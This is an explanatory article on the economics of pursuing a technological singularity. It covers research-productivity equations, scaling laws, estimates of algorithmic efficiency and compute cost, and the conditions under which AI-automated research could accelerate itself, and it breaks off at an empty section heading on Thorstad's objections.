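# The economics of pursuing a technological singularity: cost, timing and rising difficulty

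## What does pursuing a technological singularity involve, and what could make it hard?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve machines so quickly that people can no longer keep up with or predict technical progress. The name comes from mathematics, where a curve has a singularity at a point where it rises to infinity. Most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI) that becomes good enough at AI research to build its own successors. Companies and states pursuing this route pay for researchers, chips, electricity and data, and each advance may require more of these than the last. The size of that increase affects when a singularity is likely to occur and how strong the case is for funding one.

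### Definitions

Writers define the main terms differently. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) uses "singularity" in its literal mathematical sense, an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time. He uses "intelligence explosion" for something weaker, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an intelligence explosion as the strict case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Its weaker term is "self-sustaining acceleration", which means AI progress that keeps speeding up without additional human researchers or computing hardware. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. In looser and more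 common use, "intelligence explosion" means any large acceleration of AI progress that results from AI doing AI research.

An argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Hutter, shows how much these definitions differ. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that AI systems running on those computers eventually take over the research. Each doubling then also doubles the researchers' speed, so the first takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, computing speed passes every finite level within four years, which is a singularity in the strict sense.

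A process that squares its level in each equal period grows from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this type of growth as a neglected middle case. It grows faster than any exponential, and its growth rate never stops rising, so it counts as self-sustaining acceleration, but it does not reach infinity at any date.

Hardly anyone expects a singularity to reach a literal infinity. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule one out, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* holds that something outside the model must take over before the curve reaches the vertical line on the graph. Cunningham and colleagues note that the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration can also hold for a while and then lapse, producing a growth spurt.

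### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage reprinted in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. But a better designer also faces a harder design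 problem, and Good's argument does not establish whether the designer's ability or the problem's difficulty grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that the explosion may not come if ideas become harder to find, or if the process hits a bottleneck, meaning an input that other inputs cannot easily replace and that therefore limits the whole process.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern name and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and expected only an abundance of technology without it. He said the forecast could fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have fallen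 short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers would be very powerful, but there would be no runaway improvement. Vinge did not think governments could prevent a singularity that was technically possible. He argued that each advance in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

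### What the money buys

Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs to AI progress. Human researchers are one. Data is another. The rest is compute, the amount of calculation available, and it has three uses:

- Experimental compute pays for trial runs that test new ideas.
- Training compute produces the finished model.
- Inference compute runs models once they exist, including models that do research themselves.

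The final training run can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. By one estimate the paper cites, final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute together make up research effort, which produces better algorithms. Those algorithms, together with training compute and data, produce a more capable model. If the model is useful for research, it adds to research effort, and if customers pay for it, the revenue buys more chips.

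Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's result with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that uses the new method on ten times as much hardware has raised its effective compute thirtyfold. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model that matches the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This figure covers only how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and Cunningham and colleagues say a fuller account would include what models can do and how the gains vary with scale.

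### Three meanings of "difficulty"

Difficulty is only one reason a singularity might not happen. According to Hutter, the philosopher David Chalmers counts diminishing returns and limits on intelligence itself among the structural obstacles, and lists disasters, active prevention and disinclination separately. Hutter considers disinclination the most likely of all these, though still not very likely.

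Even where people want to pursue a singularity, it could be hard because much work remains, because each advance takes more work than the last, or because each unit of work is expensive. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) made an early guess about the first two. He thought the main hurdle was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. On this view, difficulty rises steeply up to the human level and very little beyond it. He guessed 1978 for the date and allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

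The three meanings can move in opposite directions. An imaginary laboratory spends $500 million a year and needs 100 researcher-years of work for its next advance.

| | Starting estimate | Fewer advances, scarce staff | Steeper climb, cheap AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances still needed | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Extra work for each advance over the last | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Total work remaining (researcher-years) | 2,596 | 2,078 | 11,333 |
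| Price per researcher-year | $1 million | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Total bill | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Years to finish | 5.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 |

With scarce staff, the laboratory finishes three years later than in the starting estimate because wages have doubled, even though the remaining work is a fifth smaller. With cheap AI labour, it finishes in less than half the time, even though the work more than quadruples. A report that AI research is "getting harder", meaning that each advance takes 50% more work than the last, could describe either case.

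### Diminishing returns and elasticity

Returns diminish when each equal increase in an input adds less output than the one before. The tenth researcher on a project, for example, usually adds less than the second did. Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. When elasticity is constant, it is the exponent on the input. With an elasticity of 0.5, output equals the input to the power 0.5, so doubling the input raises output by about 41 per cent, and doubling the output takes four times the input.

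Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects, so they are useful for analysing feedback loops. If one per cent more capability adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, and one per cent more effort adds 0.6 per cent to the rate of improvement, then one per cent more capability adds 0.3 per cent to the rate of improvement. Whether the whole loop is strong enough to keep itself accelerating depends on the sum of such products.

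### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple model in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains optimization power as the effort going into the problem and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter with that effort.

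The outcome depends on how recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system more intelligent, changes. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman works through the case where the system does practically all of the work on itself, so effort and intelligence are the same quantity. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.1 a year.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes about seven years.
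- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra ability and the extra resistance cancel out. Progress is a straight line, and successive doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years.
- If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the curve reaches infinity in year ten.

The same machine, doing all its own research, can thus improve explosively or slowly. But the formula is hard to apply to real data because Bostrom gave intelligence no unit, so nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. Hoffman also doubts the main example of falling recalcitrance, which is Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. Chipmakers seem to have sustained that doubling by putting ever more resources into development, so recalcitrance may not have fallen at all.

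### The research equation

Economists split resistance into parts that they can try to estimate. Charles Jones published the standard equation in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and Cunningham and colleagues start from it for AI:

*rate of improvement in A = E^λ × A^(1−β)*

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort, and lambda (λ) and beta (β) are constants. Some versions add another constant for the productivity of each researcher, which changes the speed of progress but not the shape of the growth curve.

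Lambda reflects how much work is duplicated. With lambda at 1, twice the effort produces twice the improvement. With lambda at 0.5, it produces only 41 per cent more, because teams working at the same time repeat each other's experiments and spend time on coordination. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this stepping on toes. When lambda is below 1, rushing reduces what the same amount of labour achieves, so a thousand researchers achieve less in one year than a hundred do in ten.

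Beta measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, an effect known as "fishing out". Efficiency's percentage growth is E^λ divided by A^β. If beta is zero, the same team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If beta is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage the team can add the next year.

To keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage, a laboratory must multiply its research effort by 2^(β/λ) each time efficiency doubles. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, each doubling requires four times the effort. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, provided that effort has been growing steadily. Here r is 0.5, so doubling cumulative effort produces half a doubling of efficiency. Much of the argument about a software intelligence explosion concerns the size of r once AI systems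 supply the effort.

The equation omits two kinds of difficulty, the price of effort and how much efficiency a superhuman system would need, so it cannot give a date or a budget by itself. The term A does not measure intelligence either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that when AI systems do the research, a rise in A means that the same hardware can run more of them, so a runaway in A is strictly an explosion of labour. The essay suggests reading such models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

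### The decisions that depend on these quantities

Predicting when the transition will happen requires estimates of how much work remains and how much effort will go into it each year. Lambda limits how far a larger budget can bring the date forward.

An investor cares about how much the next advance will cost and whether its revenue will pay for the more expensive one after it. A government deciding whether to race has to judge how many rivals can afford to keep up. Vinge assumed that some rival always could, which is less obvious if each advance costs several times as much as the last.

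The remaining decision is whether to wait. Good's opening sentence describes delay as a danger to human survival, but his proviso that the machine be docile is a reason to take more time. How to weigh the two depends partly on what would be lost by waiting a year, and on whether people could use that year to make the machine safer.

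## Is each further advance in AI harder and more expensive than the last?

Economists have measured how much harder research has become in many fields, mostly outside AI. They compare how fast something improves with how much research goes into improving it, and this method provides a standard for judging the AI figures.

### Evidence from other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) defined research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that higher wages would not count as more research effort. If output keeps growing by 3 per cent a year while the number of researchers rises tenfold, research productivity falls to a tenth of its earlier level.

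The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 7 per cent a year. The paper also compares the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the research that went into better seed, and finds that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year.

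Medicine gave similar results. Death rates from cancer and heart disease kept falling, but each year of life saved took more clinical trials and published studies. Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States less than doubled. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has halved roughly every 13 years since the 1930s. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

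Progress can continue even as it gets harder. Chip density kept doubling for four decades because the industry kept adding researchers. Their number grew 18-fold over about 21 doublings, a modest increase of roughly 15 per cent from each doubling to the next. The market for chips grew enormously in the same period, so the industry could easily afford the extra researchers.

Whether progress is getting harder also depends on the unit. Bloom and colleagues find rising difficulty under the specification they adopt, but a commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series questioned why that should be the benchmark. Their specification measures progress in percentages. If progress is measured in transistors instead, the result reverses. Density has risen about two-million-fold over those 21 doublings, so each researcher now adds over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip in a year as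 in the early 1970s.

Percentage gains are the better measure for judging whether AI progress can speed itself up, because self-sustaining acceleration means a rising growth rate. They are less useful to an investor, who wants to know what the next improvement will sell for.

### How fast the inputs to AI are growing

The inputs to AI research have grown much faster than the chip industry's research workforce did. The table gives recent estimates of yearly growth.

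| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months |
| Stock of AI chips | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Total staff at leading laboratories | 2 to 3 times | 8 to 12 months |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4 times | 9 to 10 months |
| Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector | 1.23 times | 3 years 4 months |

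The figures for compute, chips and laboratory staff come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The compute trend runs from 2010, but they warn that data on individual models has been scarce since 2024. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated the growth in training cost from 2016 onwards. Cost has grown more slowly than compute because each unit of calculation has become cheaper.

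Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips, so the largest runs have taken up a rising share of the world's AI hardware, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes that further scaling would require total compute to grow faster, when capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

The sector-wide staff figure, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is much lower than the figure for leading laboratories. Headcounts at those laboratories include people who do no research, and the companies have been hiring people away from universities and other firms. How hard AI research appears to be getting depends heavily on which figure better represents research effort.

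### Final runs and experiments

The reported cost of training a model usually covers only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or a tenth, went to the final runs that produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work.

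To get this split, Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total compute bill with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train. It counted only the run that produced each released model, not the "derisking" runs that prepare for it. The total is uncertain. In another article, Epoch AI describes the published figures as projections totaling $4 billion, with $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute.

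One company in one year is weak evidence for a general claim, but Cunningham and colleagues cite later estimates that give similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. The split may have changed since. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding tools for its staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Because most of the spending goes to experiments, finding an advance costs much more than repeating it. A rival who already knew which of OpenAI's experiments had worked could have avoided spending much of the other $4.5 billion. The figures for leading laboratories therefore describe the cost of making an advance first.

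Budgets have risen steeply since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That sum includes compute for serving customers, so it is not comparable with the $5 billion for 2024, which covered only research.

### Scaling laws as a cost curve

One reason for these budgets is that a model improves slowly and predictably as its training compute grows. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, which they fit to the results of many training runs. These laws relate a model's error in predicting text to its training compute, the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The standard version is still the "Chinchilla" law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022.

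These laws are power laws with small exponents, so each equal percentage cut in error requires multiplying compute by the same factor. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord treats this as a cost problem. He examines an early scaling law in which error is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05, so halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Ord argues that these returns are extremely poor, and that AI improved quickly despite them because developers increased their spending so much.

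Prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness, though, because a small reduction can make the difference between a model that writes working software and one that does not. Scaling laws also mainly describe the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories have published little about how returns scale in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

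The Epoch Capabilities Index comes closer to measuring usefulness by combining results from many standard tests into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on Epoch's work, report that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72, and that this relationship has looked close to constant across many orders of magnitude. Tenfold compute therefore adds about 15 points.

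Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and prices and algorithms stay the same. A model that scores 15 points higher on the index costs $1 billion, one 30 points higher costs $10 billion, and one 45 points higher costs $100 billion. The same 15-point gain therefore adds $0.9 billion to the cost of a run the first time, $9 billion the second time and $90 billion the third. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has in the past increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, which corresponds to 30 points. GPT-5 was an exception, and used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

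The choice of unit matters here, as it does for chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On the figures Tadepalli uses, the time horizon of leading models has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, while effective compute has grown about 16-fold.

If that relationship holds, doubling the time horizon takes about 2.7 times the effective compute, whether the tasks last an hour or a week. If customers pay twice as much for a model that can handle tasks twice as long, a company's costs would rise only moderately faster than its income. On the index, the same progress appears as equal steps whose cost multiplies rapidly. Ord is right about the compute needed for a given cut in error, but that does not show that the money is badly spent.

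### How quickly algorithms improve

The worked example held algorithms fixed, but in practice they improve every year. The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. This is a gain of 2.7 times a year, often rounded to 3. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of 6.3 to 1.8 times a year.

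Other early work gives similar numbers. For computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Newer estimates vary more. Among those Cunningham and colleagues list, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the gain for all of model development, including the stages after initial text training, at 3.5 times a year, while Ho (2026) puts it at 10 times. Over three years, these rates compound to 43-fold and 1,000-fold improvements, so forecasts will differ greatly depending on which estimate they use.

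Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated the sources of these gains. They retrained older types of model with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the amounts of compute that leading laboratories use. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining changes, which help equally at any size, contributed a factor of about 2.6, or 9 per cent a year.

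Better algorithms are hard to separate from bigger budgets because an innovation may save little compute on a small run and a great deal on a large one. Part of the measured improvement in algorithms therefore appeared only because laboratories kept spending more on compute. Cunningham and colleagues, describing the same research, report that efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models and 1.5 a year at small scale. A laboratory with fixed hardware should not expect to sustain the faster rate.

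Tadepalli combines four of these measurements, giving half the weight to one based on the price of running models, and reaches a central estimate of a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the studies measure different things over different periods.

### The price of a fixed capability

The price of using a model of a given standard has also fallen. In a separate paper, *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on several tests. To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Because companies compete to host these models, profit margins distort the price trend less than they might for a proprietary model.

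Tadepalli reports an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic improvements cut the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, by a factor of 3.2 each year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Better value in hardware contributed a further factor of about 1.3, so the total cost fell to roughly a quarter each year. The algorithmic factor is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found for training. The estimate rests on a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and it depends strongly on the score chosen.

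Raw prices have fallen much faster. In a 2025 Epoch AI analysis cited by Tadepalli, Cottier and colleagues found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. These declines reflect changes in companies' pricing decisions as well as better hardware and algorithms.

Developers also shift costs from running models to training them. One method is distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. Another is overtraining, in which a small model is trained on far more data than would be efficient if training were the only expense. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that cutting the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

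A developer might, for example, spend an extra $90 million on training to reduce the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 0.1 cents. The extra training pays for itself after ten billion answers, which makes it a good investment for a popular product. Customers see a 90 per cent fall in price, but the developer's training bill has gone up and no one has discovered a better algorithm.

Falling prices are an unreliable measure of how easy AI research has become. A cheap model that matches an older one on a test may be weaker on tasks the test leaves out, particularly if its developer trained it with such tests in mind.

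### Why frontier costs rise while older capabilities get cheaper

Improvements in efficiency both lower the price of last year's capability and allow a more capable model this year. The table assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples, the price of a unit of compute falls by a factor of 1.3, and the leading laboratory multiplies its training compute by 4.5.

| Year | Cost of matching the original model | Cost of the newest model | Effective compute of the newest model |
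|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 | $26 million | $350 million | 13.5 |
| 2 | $6.6 million | $1.2 billion | 182 |
| 3 | $1.7 million | $4.1 billion | 2,460 |

After three years, matching the first model's capability costs less than a fiftieth of what it did originally, while the newest model costs about forty times as much as the first. The laboratory chose to spend more; it could have spent $100 million again each year and still had a better model, because the same money would have bought 3.9 times as much effective compute as the year before.

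On the Epoch index, the constant budget adds about 9 points a year and the rising budget adds about 17. The laboratory therefore has to increase its spending 3.5-fold every year to progress a little less than twice as fast. If it waited about 20 months instead, cheaper compute and better algorithms would increase its effective compute tenfold, which is worth 15 points, without raising the cost of a run.

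The table makes the rising budget look somewhat worse than it has been. Training costs grew by only about 2.4 times a year, by Cottier and colleagues' estimate, because laboratories also learned to get more calculation out of each chip. The table also makes the constant budget look better than it would be for the field as a whole. One laboratory can hold its budget steady and still benefit from others' discoveries, but if every laboratory did this, there would be fewer experiments and efficiency would probably stop tripling.

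### Does higher spending mean that research is getting harder?

Spending may have risen because inputs have become more expensive, because laboratories want to move faster, or because each advance takes more work. Only the last would mean that AI research has become harder in the sense that Bloom and colleagues measured.

When prices change, growth in spending can understate or overstate growth in research inputs. If a laboratory triples its spending on compute while each dollar buys 1.3 times as much, it gets 3.9 times as much compute. If it triples its payroll while salaries double, it gets only 1.5 times as many people. Economists have a ready-made price index for most of the industries they study, but Cunningham and colleagues say that none fits AI research, because the price of compute falls rapidly and wages do not.

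Speeding up research raises the cost of each advance even when ideas are no harder to find. If lambda (duplicated work) is 0.5 and beta (scarcer ideas) is zero in the research equation, a laboratory that wants to improve efficiency three times as fast must put in nine times as much effort each year. Each advance then takes a third of the time and costs three times as much. An outsider who saw that increase in the accounts might conclude that the field was running out of ideas.

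At least some of the money laboratories have spent seems to have gone on faster progress. METR found that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards, and the confidence intervals for the two figures do not overlap. Spending rose over the same years. Time horizons also reflect larger training runs, however, so the faster doubling does not establish that research itself became more productive.

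A better test is how much research effort each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has taken. The next table shows how much more effort each doubling requires than the one before, using three measures of effort from Tadepalli and both the older and the highest estimates of efficiency growth.

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | If efficiency grows 2.7 times a year | If efficiency grows 10 times a year |
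|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23 times | 16% more | 6% more |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2.4 times | 83% more | 30% more |
| Laboratory staff and experimental compute | 3.2 times | 124% more | 41% more |

In every case each doubling takes more effort than the last, so AI research appears to be getting harder, but how much harder is very uncertain. At the low end, AI resembles the chip industry, where each doubling took about 15 per cent more researchers. At the high end, effort more than doubles each time, and ten further doublings would take over 3,000 times today's effort.

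The low figures are plausible for the years before 2022, when leading laboratories relied heavily on research published by others. They are less convincing now that those laboratories keep many of their methods secret and run experiments that few others can afford. The estimate of 2.7 times a year comes from data that ends in 2023, while the laboratory staff figures start in late 2022, so the table combines growth rates from different periods.

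Even good data on growth rates could not distinguish the effect of duplicated work from that of scarcer ideas. Each doubling of efficiency requires twice the effort if lambda and beta are both 1, and also if both are 0.5. In the second case, ideas become harder to find half as quickly, but extra researchers are less useful. Telling the two cases apart would require a period in which effort changed abruptly, or an experiment in which some teams received more staff or compute than others.

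Laboratories have certainly made some of the easiest improvements already. Tadepalli gives two examples: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each was a large gain that laboratories could make only once. No one knows how many comparable gains remain, and the number already found does not help to estimate it.

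Most of the figures that would narrow the range are internal to the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish their total research spending each year, a price index that they construct themselves, the training compute of models released since 2024, and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers.

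## Do diminishing returns stop AI from speeding up its own development?

Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency seems to take more research effort than the one before. As long as people supply that effort, companies must keep adding staff to hold progress steady. If AI systems supply it, better algorithms also enlarge the research workforce, and progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Diminishing returns prevent this speedup only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

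### The break-even point

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the laboratory's hardware is fixed. In this case, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats research effort as proportional to algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI systems, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If better algorithms instead reduce the compute needed for training, the same chips can produce a more capable system, which the paper assumes is equivalent to having proportionally more researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable".

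In the research equation, the percentage growth of efficiency A is E^λ divided by A^β. If effort E rises in proportion to A, this becomes:

*growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)*

As A rises, the growth rate rises if lambda is larger than beta, stays constant if they are equal (exponential growth), and falls if lambda is smaller. Since r is lambda divided by beta, progress speeds itself up only if r is greater than 1. When r equals 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last but also doubles the effort available, so the growth rate doesn't change.

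Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table sets λ at 1 and assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 91 years | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months | No limit |
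| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

A modest difference in r greatly changes how long many doublings take. Efficiency doubles twenty times, a millionfold gain, in 91 years if r is 0.7 and in about eight months if r is 1.2. The early stages differ much less. Even at 0.7, efficiency rises a thousandfold in the first four and a half years, or nearly fivefold a year, which is within the range of estimates for recent progress.

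### Physical ceilings

The totals of 9.2 and 3.6 months could never occur in practice. If r stayed at 1.9, the thirtieth doubling would take about three minutes, and by then a model would need only a billionth of the compute it needed at the start. Chan and colleagues note that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited, so r must eventually fall below 1.

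Some software has little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs a calculation already uses half of what a chip can theoretically do, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better code can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may do so again.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings, before reaching its limit after AI systems have taken over AI research. Since effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden gave each of their model's inputs a wide range of possible values and ran the model on many random combinations. This shows how uncertainty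 in the inputs affects the results, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable.

If r stayed constant up to the ceiling, the ceiling would limit how far an acceleration went but have little effect on how soon it came. With r at 1.2, the first 20 doublings take eight of the nine months. A gradual rise in difficulty is more plausible, however. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research that becomes harder as it approaches the limit of current methods. In its illustrative scenario, the rate at which research gets harder has doubled by halfway to the limit and is five times its starting level by 80 per cent of the way. Progress amplifies itself for a time but stops doing so before it reaches the limit. A new type of AI architecture could move the limit and start another period of self-amplifying progress.

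Burtsev also finds that the time needed to build and deploy a successor limits how fast improvements can compound. If each small improvement leads to one and a half times as much improvement in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the effect takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the laboratory does.

### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for something like the r condition in 2010, before the current estimates existed. His "proportionality thesis", as quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), holds that within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

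Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds at every step, each machine can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the fiftieth machine is about 117 times as intelligent as a person. If each improvement is instead half the size of the last, the improvements are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, and the machines never get more than about 21 per cent above the human level.

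Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was somewhat better at design and designed the computer, while an average person designs hardly anything important. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", described in Harris (2024), *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this comparison shows at most that the thesis holds at some points on the scale, whereas an explosion requires it to hold all the way up. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design things, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not design the first computer.

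The thesis also leaves out time. If every generation takes a year, the 10 per cent gains produce exponential growth at a constant rate. For the growth rate to rise, more intelligent designers must work faster or make larger percentage gains.

### Yudkowsky's three cases

Yudkowsky asked how large the returns are when an AI system reinvests its gains in improving itself. He introduced the problem with the example of a nuclear pile, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split further atoms. The pile's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a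 second.

He offered the pile as an illustration and said that he was not arguing by analogy. He then described three positions on AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Returns are logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount of improvement. A system that invests a million units of work gains six units. When it reinvests those six, its gain rises only from 6 to about 6.000003, and the process stalls almost at once.
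- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI gradually raises the growth rate, but no single system dominates.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains. An AI system could improve its own hardware and algorithms, so human history understates its likely rate of growth.

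In support of the third position, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Larger gains in intelligence had not required exponentially more evolutionary work. He admitted that this was greatly oversimplified. Changes that evolution produced easily may also be hard for engineers, and vice versa.

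Without calculating k, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the return curve it believed in, so that historical evidence could count against that curve.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

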